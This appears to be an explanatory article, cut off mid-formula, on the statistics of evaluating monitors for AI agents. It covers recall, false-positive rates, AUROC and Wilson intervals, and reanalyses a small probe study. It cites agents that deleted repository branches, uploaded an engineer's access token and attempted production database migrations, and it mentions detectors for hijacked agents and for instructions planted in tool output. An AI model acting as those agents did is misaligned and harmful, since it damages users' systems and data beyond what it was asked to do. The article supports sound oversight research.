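# The limits of small evaluations of monitors for AI agents

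## What is a monitor for an AI agent, and how is it scored?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web or sends email, then reads the results and chooses its next step. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also calls it a transcript or trace. A monitor is a model, classifier or rule that reviews the agent's behaviour and flags or blocks what looks harmful or faulty.

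AI agents need monitoring because they sometimes take harmful actions in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use of coding agents. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations against a production database. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks users to approve commands and file changes. Users accept 93% of these requests, and over time many stop looking closely at what they approve. A monitor can take over some of that checking, but someone then has to measure how often it misses harmful actions. Many published estimates rest on a few dozen examples, on labels that another model produced, or on tests drawn from the same tasks the developers used to build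 the monitor.

### Kinds of monitor and ways of using them

The easiest monitor to build is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it what to look for. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that covertly pursue their own goals, defines a monitor as this combination of model and prompt. The model sees the agent's outward behaviour but not its private reasoning, writes out an argument, and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If it refuses or returns no usable score, the researchers record a 5, and such conventions affect the results.

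A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that turns a language model's activations (the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text) into a score. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Their probes screen users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not agents' actions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes probes for agents that read the activations just before a tool call and estimate whether the step needs a tool and how risky the call is. These estimates determine whether the call goes ahead, waits for review or stops. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data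 an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that training a probe takes only tens to hundreds of labelled examples.

Fixed rules use no learned model. A rule might allow every tool that cannot change anything, or block every command that matches a pattern. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that makes no language-model calls and reads only the records an agent already produces. The monitor takes a median of 7 microseconds per trajectory, compared with 3.6 seconds of language-model time for the agent's own run. However, it filters only one type of failure, errors in executing tools.

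Developers often combine these kinds of monitor. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes blocking monitors, which check an action before it runs and can stop it, from asynchronous monitors, which review trajectories later, often in large batches. Claude Code's auto mode is a blocking monitor. Fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the user's project. A prompted model judges most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this check runs by default on the Pro,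 Max, Ultra and Team plans.

Where a monitor sits changes what counts as a success when it is scored. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that score each session once, after it has finished. When such a detector catches a hijacked session, an analyst learns about it afterwards, which is useful but too late to prevent anything in that session.

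### One hundred actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them bad and 90 harmless, and a monitor gives each one a suspicion score from 1 to 4. The monitor flags every action that scores above a threshold, which its operator must choose. With a threshold of 2, it flags actions that score 3 or 4. The following table shows invented results for this threshold.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
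| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of bad actions that the monitor flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-negative rate is what remains, 2 of 10, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags: 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision runs the other way and asks what share of the flags are right. Here it is 8 of 17, or 47%, so more than half of the alarms are false even though the monitor leaves nine harmless actions in ten alone. (Precision also falls as bad actions become rarer, which recall and the false-positive rate do not.)

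Accuracy is a poor measure here because so few of the actions should be flagged. The monitor gets 89 of the 100 actions right, but a monitor that never flagged anything would get 90 right.

The false-positive rate depends on which harmless cases the testers chose. One detector trained by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 12% of ordinary benign trajectories but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that resemble bad ones. A study could correctly report either figure as the detector's false-positive rate.

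Now move the threshold. The monitor and its scores stay exactly as they were.

| Flag scores above | Bad actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 50% | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 90% | 30% | 25% |

A lower threshold catches more bad actions but raises more false alarms. Auto mode, a working product, shows the same tradeoff, though there it comes from adding a second check. Its fast filter, told to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of real actions in which Claude had overstepped its user's wishes. Adding a slower check of whatever the filter flagged lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%.

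The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so no formula gives it. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack because real attacks are very rare. Apollo Research's monitors return a severity score, and the user chooses the threshold. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before looking at the test results, because a threshold chosen on the test cases will suit those cases better than any others. Abbasi and colleagues used training data to set each detector's threshold at the point where it flagged 80% of the attacks. One of the detectors then flagged 68% of the attacks in new cases from the same benchmark.

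### What AUROC summarises and what it leaves out

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold and report AUROC instead (the name stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one bad case and one harmless case at random. AUROC is the probability that the bad one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the bad action and S⁻ the score of the harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented set has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one bad and one harmless action. In the threshold table, the counts for scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 5, 3, 1 and 1 for bad actions and 1, 8, 18 and 63 for harmless ones. The bad action scores higher in 751 pairs and ties in 110. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (751 + 55) / 900, or about 0.90.

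AUROC is a fair summary of how well a monitor ranks cases overall, but it doesn't show what happens at the top of the ranking, where alarms come from. A second monitor, B, could have the same AUROC of 0.90 as the monitor above, A, if it gave its highest score to nine harmless actions, ranked all ten bad actions just below them, and put the other 81 harmless actions at the bottom. Each bad action would then outrank 81 of the 90 harmless ones. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless actions, which here means four, A catches five of the ten bad actions with its threshold at 3, while B catches none.

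*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real example close to monitor B, a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in the output of one of its tools. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate. The two figures use different units, since the AUROC compares single runs and each case groups ten attempts at the same task. The test also had two fewer bad cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. The result is therefore a reason not to read AUROC as a detection rate, but it does not estimate how often probes fail.

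A monitor's false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts actions, attempts or whole tasks. For example, if a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless attempts, and a harmless task includes ten attempts with independent chances of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Labels and intervals

The ten bad actions in the invented example were bad by definition, but in a real study someone or something has to decide which actions are bad. The verdict that the study treats as correct is called the reference label. It might come from a person who read the trajectory, from a language model, or from the fact that researchers inserted a failure themselves. Every rate above measures agreement with that label. Apollo Research, whose labels came from a pipeline of several language models, acknowledges that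 a monitor scores well in its study to the extent that it agrees with the pipeline.

The measured recall also depends on chance. Ten bad actions are a small sample of those the agent might take, and another ten might have given six catches, or ten. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If someone drew many new sets of ten bad actions from the same source and calculated a 95% interval from each, at least about 95% of those intervals would contain the monitor's true recall. For 8 catches out of 10, a standard exact method gives an interval from 44% to 97%. The false-positive rate is based on 90 actions and has a narrower interval, roughly 5% to 18%. Both intervals assume that the cases are independent, which is not true of ten attempts at the same task.

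### Three claims a study may make

The most modest claim is that, in this test, the monitor flagged bad actions at a higher rate than harmless ones. It flagged 8 of the 10 bad actions and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. If the labels are right, this claim is true however few cases there were.

A larger claim is that the monitor would also separate new cases of the same kind. Supporting this claim requires a sample that fairly represents that kind of case, test cases that played no part in building the monitor, and enough of them to give a usefully narrow confidence interval. Even then, the false alarm rate on new cases can exceed the rate a threshold was set to allow. In Gao's test on planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new tasks from the same benchmark.

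Operators care whether a monitor would work in deployment. To support that claim, evaluators must fix the threshold in advance, show that false alarms would be manageable on real traffic and that recall is high enough to make the monitor useful, and give some reason to think the traffic resembles the test. Gao sets out a comparable scale for probes. At the lowest level, a probe's score ranks unseen cases well. At a higher level, it adds information beyond the visible record, and at the highest, it works as an alarm. He applied the scale to four settings. None reached the highest level, and two stopped at the lowest.

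One of those two had an AUROC of 0.87 but no usable threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%, Gao needed at least 59 independent harmless cases, but he had only 23. If more than 5% of harmless cases score above a threshold, the chance that *m* independent cases all score at or below it is less than 0.95ᵐ, and that bound first drops below 5% when *m* is 59.

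Four limits recur in small studies of monitors, and each weakens a different step in reasoning from a good score to good performance in deployment. With few examples, a good result could be due to chance, so it is weaker evidence about new cases of the same kind. Proxy labels stand in for the truth, so a monitor can agree with them and still be wrong about the action, even on the cases tested. In self-judging, the model that produced an output, or a close relative of it, grades that output. A favourable grade is then weaker evidence that the output is sound, because the grader may share the mistakes it is supposed to find. In-domain testing uses the same tasks, agents or data source that the monitor was built on, so a good result is weaker evidence about deployment, where the cases may be of another kind.

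## What can a study with 35 labelled examples show?

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, describe a monitor that detects when an agent on a long reasoning task repeats earlier arguments (looping), wanders away from the task (drifting) or stops making progress (getting stuck). The monitor then adds a short piece of guidance to the agent's instructions. One version is a prompted language model, and another, which needs less computation, is a probe. For the probe, they report an AUROC of 0.84 and an average improvement of 0.47 standard deviations in the quality of the agent's work, with no measurable increase in running time.

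The study combines few examples, proxy labels, self-judging and in-domain testing. It acknowledges these limits and gives enough detail for a reader to check the numbers, but it reports no confidence intervals. The intervals, tests and category averages below were recalculated from its tables and do not appear in the study.

### The design

The main experiment uses Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, as the agent, the language-model version of the monitor, and the judge. The agent works through each task in six steps. After every second step, the monitor reads the agent's three most recent steps, classifies the agent as looping, drifting, stuck or on track, and writes guidance if it judges that guidance is needed. The judge scores each of the agent's steps from 0 to 10 for relevance, progress and coherence.

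The probe uses the agent's activations. Gemma processes text through 42 layers in turn, and each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 2,560 numbers. Khan and Khan average those numbers over the last ten tokens of a step. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these averages into a probability that the agent's reasoning has degraded. They trained one probe at each of four candidate layers (20, 28, 34 and 40). In use, the probe intervenes when the probability exceeds 0.55.

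Khan and Khan took their training labels from the language-model monitor, which they ran at every step, for eight steps per task. They merged the labels "looping", "drifting" and "stuck" into a single "degraded" label. Their best collection had 35 examples, 10 degraded and 25 on track. No person checked the labels, so a probe that copied the language model's mistakes would score better than one that avoided them.

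The main experiment used six tasks of three kinds. Two were puzzles with no agreed answer, the Liar Paradox and the Ship of Theseus, which can easily lead the agent to loop. Two were open-ended, a question about consciousness and a startup design, which can easily lead it to drift. The last two, choosing a database and designing an algorithm, were structured tasks with a clear end product. The agent did each task three times without a monitor, three times with the language-model monitor and three times with the probe, for a total of 54 runs. Some of these tasks had also supplied the probe's training examples.

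Khan and Khan list all of these problems in a section on threats to validity, and they ask readers to treat the work as a feasibility study. They plan to collect at least 200 examples per class and to bring in an outside judge. They are more candid than many small studies, but readers still have to calculate how far to discount each number.

### How precise is an AUROC of 0.84?

| Layer | AUROC on the training examples | Cross-validated AUROC |
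|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| 28 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
| 34 | 1.000 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.72 |

The perfect scores in the middle column carry almost no information. Unless the points lie in some special arrangement, a probe with 2,560 adjustable weights can separate 35 points under any labelling, including one made by tossing a coin. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, note that a classifier tested on its own small training set usually makes no errors.

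Cross-validation is the usual way around this when data are scarce. The researcher splits the examples into parts called folds, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been used as the test. The scores in the right-hand column therefore come from examples the probe was not trained on.

To put an interval around such a score, one needs its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. With 10 degraded and 25 on-track examples there are 250 pairs to rank, but each example appears in many pairs, so they don't count as 250 separate trials. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that allows for the overlap:

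SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀) }

Here θ is the AUROC, n₁ the number of bad cases and n₀ the number of harmless ones. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen bad cases both outrank a randomly chosen harmless one, and Q₂ the probability that one bad case outranks two harmless ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the exact distribution makes little difference to the result. They recommend a simple, slightly cautious approximation:

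Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

For an AUROC of 0.84, Q₁ is 0.724 and Q₂ is 0.767. With 10 and 25 cases, the standard error is 0.084. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.67 to 1.00, so the true AUROC could be mediocre or nearly perfect.

The upper end of that interval is just above 1, which is impossible. Hanley and McNeil warn that the distribution of estimates becomes lopsided as the true area approaches 1, so a symmetric interval fits badly. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale, a standard way to keep it between 0 and 1, gives about 0.61 to 0.95.

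Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten degraded examples. If Khan and Khan had collected 250 on-track examples instead of 25, with the same ten degraded ones, the standard error would have fallen only from 0.084 to 0.079. With their target of 200 examples in each class, it would have been 0.020, and the same AUROC would have had an interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.88. Measuring how good a probe is takes more than the tens of examples that may be enough to train it.

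Even so, the 0.84 is probably not due to chance. If the probe's scores were unrelated to the labels, the expected result would be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.11, and 0.84 is about three standard errors above that. Chance would produce a result that high in fewer than one in a hundred studies, even with four layers to choose from. So the study offers some evidence that Gemma's activations carry information about the labels Gemma itself assigned, provided that the 35 examples are independent.

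The 35 examples are almost certainly not independent. At eight steps per task, they could come from as few as five runs, and the steps of one run share a topic and much of their wording. If most of the degraded labels came from one or two tasks, a probe could score well by recognising the task. Khan and Khan don't break the labels down by task or say whether steps from one run could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, cross-validation may not test the probe on anything new.

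Brain imaging studies had the same problem years earlier. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, calculated that 100 independent test cases give a classifier's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points either way. Cross-validation on 100 simulated cases had errors of about 10 points. Errors were larger still on real brain data, partly because samples from the same person resemble one another. A public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from scans scored every entry on 30 people and then on another 28, and an entry's two scores differed by up to about 15 points in either direction. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapts Varoquaux's simulations to AUROC and also finds that the error bars researchers usually draw from cross-validation are too narrow.

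### Picking the best of four layers

Khan and Khan report 0.84, the score for layer 28, because it was the highest of the four. Choosing the highest score biases the result upward. Each score is the layer's true AUROC plus some chance error, and the error in the highest score is likely to be positive. Suppose the four layers were equally good, and each score was as likely to fall above the true AUROC as below it. If the errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true AUROC with probability 1 − (½)⁴, or about 94%. All four probes were tested on the same examples, so their errors are correlated and the probability is lower, but the bias is still upward.

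Varma and Simon measured how large this effect can get. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, each with 6,000 random features unrelated to the labels, so no classifier could achieve an error rate below 50% on new data. For each classifier, they then picked the setting with the lowest cross-validated error. This error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. For the first type, it was below 30% in nearly a fifth of the datasets. Choosing among four layers leaves much less room for luck than choosing from Varma and Simon's long lists of settings, so the inflation here should be smaller.

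The evidence that layer 28 is better than its neighbours is very weak. Khan and Khan don't give the number of folds. With five, a common choice, each fold would hold two degraded and five on-track examples, giving ten degraded/on-track pairs to rank per fold and fifty in total. All four published scores are multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with five folds. If there were five, layer 28 ranked 42 pairs correctly and layer 20 ranked 39. The four layers average 0.765, and if they are equally good, that is a better estimate of their performance than layer 28's 0.84.

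Varma and Simon's remedy is nested cross-validation. The researcher holds out some examples, chooses the layer by cross-validating on the rest, tests the chosen probe on the held-out examples, and then repeats the procedure with different examples held out. In Varma and Simon's simulations, the method gave nearly unbiased estimates. It requires no new data, but with ten degraded examples the estimate would still be very imprecise.

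### An undefined score

In a later session, Khan and Khan collected 32 examples, of which only 3 were degraded. The cross-validated AUROC for this collection is undefined because three degraded examples can cover at most three folds, and a fold without any has no degraded example to rank against the others. According to *Version 1.6* (2024), the release notes for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the AUROC function returns "not a number" and a warning for such a fold. Any average that includes the fold is also undefined.

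Khan and Khan report the undefined result and explain it, when they could have left the collection out. The result matters more than they suggest, because the six-task experiment belongs to this later session. The improvement of 0.47 comes from the same session, whose probe learned from three degraded examples, and nobody knows how well that probe ranks examples. The AUROC of 0.84 describes a different probe, which learned from ten.

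### Did the monitor improve the agent's work?

Khan and Khan measure improvement with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores with and without the monitor, divided by the standard deviation between runs. A positive value means Gemma, as judge, gave higher scores on average to the runs with a monitor. By the convention they follow, a value above 0.8 is a large effect.

| Task | Kind | Language-model monitor | Probe |
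|---|---|---|---|
| Liar Paradox | Loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | Drift-prone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | Drift-prone | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The average is +0.47 for the probe and +0.05 for the language-model monitor. Treating the six tasks as a sample of the tasks an agent might face, a 95% interval for the average is

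mean ± t × s / √6

where s is the standard deviation across tasks and t is 2.57 for six values. For the probe, s is 0.98 and the interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.5. For the language-model monitor it runs from about −0.7 to 0.8. Both include zero, and both reach far enough below it to allow a medium-sized harm (0.5 to 0.8 by the same convention). Khan and Khan print "± 0.893" beside the probe's average, but that is the spread of the task results, and a reader could easily mistake it for the margin of error on the mean.

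They also present the probe as the better of the two monitors. The gap between them averages about 0.4 across the six tasks, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.0. Because that interval includes zero, the results don't settle this comparison either.

The averages depend mostly on one task, the Liar Paradox. Without it, the probe's average falls from 0.47 to 0.16 and the language-model monitor's falls slightly below zero. It was also the only task in Khan and Khan's first experiment, so they had already seen a monitor do well on it before they ran the other five.

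The results for single tasks are weaker still, because each compares three runs with three. A standard t-test then reaches the usual 5% significance level only when *d* is at least 2.27, and none of the twelve values in the table is that large. The value −0.82, which appears three times, is what the formula gives when five of the six runs have the same score and the other differs in the baseline's favour. The size of that gap doesn't affect *d*, because a bigger gap raises the difference in means and the standard deviation in proportion. A tenth of a point on one run would therefore be enough to produce a "large" harmful effect. On the Ship of Theseus, both monitors have a value of −0.82 and are compared with the same three baseline runs, so one unusually good baseline run could account for both results.

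Repetition is a better outcome measure in one respect, because it doesn't require a judge. Khan and Khan measure it as the number of distinct words that two consecutive steps share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either step. They report that the language-model monitor cut repetition by 52% to 62% on loop-prone tasks, but those figures come from only two sessions, both on the Liar Paradox. Across the six tasks, the same monitor had an average effect on repetition of +0.01, which is not a reduction. The probe did better, at −0.65, but its interval runs from about −1.8 to 0.5, which includes zero.

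A separate experiment tested the language-model monitor on two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The monitor intervened about once per run, but the quality score changed by 0.000 for both models. Khan and Khan suggest that models this small may be unable to act on guidance. The score may also have failed to reflect changes in quality, because it came from a simple rule based mainly on the length and completeness of the response, and an answer can get better or worse without changing either.

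### When to use the monitor

Khan and Khan think their most useful finding is that the benefit depends on the kind of task. They suggest using a monitor on loop-prone and drift-prone tasks and leaving it off on structured ones, where, they write, the "companion causes harm". They base this advice on a table of average effects for each kind of task. Each average covers two tasks and can be checked against the results above.

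| Kind of task | Monitor | Published average | Average of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-prone | Language model | +0.37 | −0.06 |
| Loop-prone | Probe | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| Drift-prone | Language model | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Drift-prone | Probe | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Structured | Language model | −0.29 | −0.03 |
| Structured | Probe | 0.00 | +0.37 |

Three of the six published category averages don't match the single-task results. The mistake is probably in the category table, because the single-task results reproduce the overall averages of 0.47 and 0.05 that Khan and Khan report elsewhere, while the published category averages do not.

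With the recalculated averages, most of the pattern disappears. The language-model monitor makes almost no difference on loop-prone or structured tasks. The probe's average on structured tasks is close to its average on drift-prone ones, so these data give no reason to switch it off there. The only harmful result on a structured task is the language-model monitor's −0.82 on the database decision, and a single run could have produced it.

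Even with correct averages, the advice would not have been safe. The probe's +0.61 on loop-prone tasks is the average of two tasks, one showing a very large benefit and the other a large harm. A t-interval from those two values runs from about −18 to 19, so two tasks are too few to characterise a kind of task.

### Better scores with no intervention

In several experiments the monitor never intervened, and the agent still scored as well as the baseline or better. Khan and Khan call this a "presence effect" and offer three possible explanations: bias in the model's assessment of its own work, random variation between runs, and priming of the agent when the monitor starts up. They present the effect as an observation to follow up and don't claim to have found a mechanism.

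Priming is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the system. The agent's next step depends on the task, its previous steps and any guidance from the monitor. The probe only reads activations, and the language-model monitor runs as a separate call. If the monitor sends no guidance, the agent therefore receives exactly what it would have received without a monitor, unless a software fault lets something through.

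The remaining possible explanations are chance and judge bias. Khan and Khan ran the agent at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its output vary from run to run, and three runs are too few to average out that variation. Judge bias could contribute only if Gemma, the judge, could tell which runs had a monitor, and with no intervention the text alone wouldn't show this. Khan and Khan don't say whether they hid this information from Gemma.

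Runs without an intervention could have been used to measure the experiment's noise, because they compare the agent with itself. A real effect would have to stand out from that noise. But Khan and Khan don't report how many of the 36 monitored runs in the six-task experiment had no intervention, so we can't tell how much of the probe's +0.47 came from runs in which it did nothing.

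## How many examples does a claim about a monitor need?

Most claims about monitors are proportions, such as a recall of 90% or a false-positive rate of 0.4%. They should be reported with confidence intervals, just as AUROCs should. The interval formula most people learn first works badly for monitor tests because they usually have few bad cases and results close to 0% or 100%.

### Where the usual interval fails

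Suppose a monitor catches *k* of *n* bad cases, so that its measured recall is p = k/n. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

The square-root term is the standard error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The bell curve fits poorly when there are few results. The formula also calculates the standard error from the measured recall, which may be quite different from the true recall.

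For 8 catches in 10, the usual interval runs from 55% to 105%, although a catch rate can't exceed 100%. For 10 catches in 10, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if ten cases had proved the monitor perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. The upper end passes 100% when the monitor misses one or two of 10 bad cases, or one to three of 100.

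### The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. It takes each possible true recall θ in turn and checks whether the measured recall lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that θ itself would produce:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √[θ(1 − θ)/n]

The interval consists of every θ that passes. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

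[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 catches in 10, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 10/13.84, or 72.2%. As a check, if the true recall were 72.2%, the standard error for ten cases would be 14.2 percentage points, and a perfect score would be 27.8 points above that recall, or 1.96 standard errors.

The Beta posterior comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown recall as having a probability distribution. Before the test, the method assumes every recall from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *k* catches and *n* − *k* misses, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). For 10 out of 10 this is Beta(11, 1), under which the probability that recall is below *x* is x¹¹. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% interval from 0.025^(1/11) to 0.975^(1/11), or 71.5% to 99.8%.

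Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true recall, but only if you accept the starting assumption. In practice the two methods agree closely. Under both, a monitor that catches ten out of ten bad cases in a test could still miss more than a quarter of bad cases overall.

### How often each interval contains the true value

To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

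At 100 results, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, direct calculation gives coverage of about 87% at 30 results, 77% at 10 and 50% at 3. Coverage is so low at 3 results because every count of successes from 0 to 3 is equally likely when the true rate is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the datasets are therefore all successes or all failures, and their intervals have no width, so they miss the true rate.

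Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson and Beta intervals had close to 95% coverage at every sample size. The exact method, which gave 44% to 97% for 8 catches in 10, never falls below 95% coverage, but its intervals are wider than necessary. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times and uses the spread of the resampled averages, did about as badly as the usual interval. If a monitor caught ten out of ten, every resample would also show ten out of ten, so the interval would have zero width.

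The comparison somewhat favours the Beta interval because the simulation draws true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that its average coverage is right. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which models tended to do well or badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally covered no worse than the usual ones and often did better. The Wilson interval makes no assumption about which recalls are likely, so its good result is more persuasive.

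An average over all possible rates also understates the problem for a good monitor. A monitor with a true recall of 95% will catch all the bad cases in a test of 30 about 21% of the time. The usual interval then has zero width at 100%, so it misses the true recall. In this test, the usual interval contains the true recall about 78% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 94%.

Bowyer and colleagues were responding in part to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, of Anthropic, recommends the usual interval for language-model evaluations and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend error bars on every result and warn against treating related questions as independent. Miller justifies the usual method for "a large number of questions", and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands.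 They don't name a size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the data.

Miller gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions, which lies between the two regimes. For a score of 137 out of 164, the usual interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, so the choice hardly matters. But if a monitor raised no false alarms on 164 harmless cases, the usual interval would be 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 2.3%. The usual interval fails here, with the same number of cases, because the rarer outcome, a false alarm, never occurred. Evaluators of monitors often have only a handful of misses or false alarms, so they should follow Bowyer and colleagues, especially as the Wilson interval takes no more work.

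In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results, based on simulated tests with 15 to 100 cases. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases, and his software reports no statistics below 15.

### How quickly the interval narrows

The table gives Wilson intervals for recall at four sample sizes, assuming independent cases.

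| Bad cases | Interval if the monitor catches 90% | Width in percentage points | Interval if it catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 39 | 72% to 100% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 17 | 93% to 100% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 8 | 98% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 4 | 99.6% to 100% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. Ten bad cases are too few to distinguish a monitor that misses two in five from one that misses one in fifty. Fifty are enough to show that a monitor catches most of what it should, but a claim such as "recall is 90%, give or take two points" needs about a thousand. Only bad cases count towards these totals, so a test with 10 bad cases and 10,000 harmless ones still counts as a test of 10.

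*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for evaluating language models in which evaluators choose the width of the uncertainty interval in advance and add samples until the interval is that narrow. For a monitor, the added samples would have to be new cases, not repeated runs on the old ones.

### No false alarms in *n* cases

Developers usually want a false-positive rate far below 1%. Even if a test produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

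If the true false-positive rate is *f* and the harmless cases are independent, the chance of no false alarm in *n* cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *f*, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, which leaves

f ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a monitor with no false alarms in 300 harmless cases could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Gao's minimum of 59 cases for a 5% rate comes from the exact equation that the rule approximates. The rule also applies to misses. To show that recall is above 99%, an evaluator would need to see the monitor catch about 300 bad cases in a row.

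One false alarm raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. An evaluator who sees one false alarm therefore needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim of a rate of at most 0.1%.

Planning for exactly 3,000 cases is also risky, because the monitor's true false-positive rate has to be well below the permitted rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the monitor will get through 3,000 cases without a false alarm only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

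### When bad actions are rare

Monitors need such low false-positive rates when the base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, is low. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reports for auto mode's two-stage check. In a million actions, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags are right.

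In general, for a base rate π, a recall R and a false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

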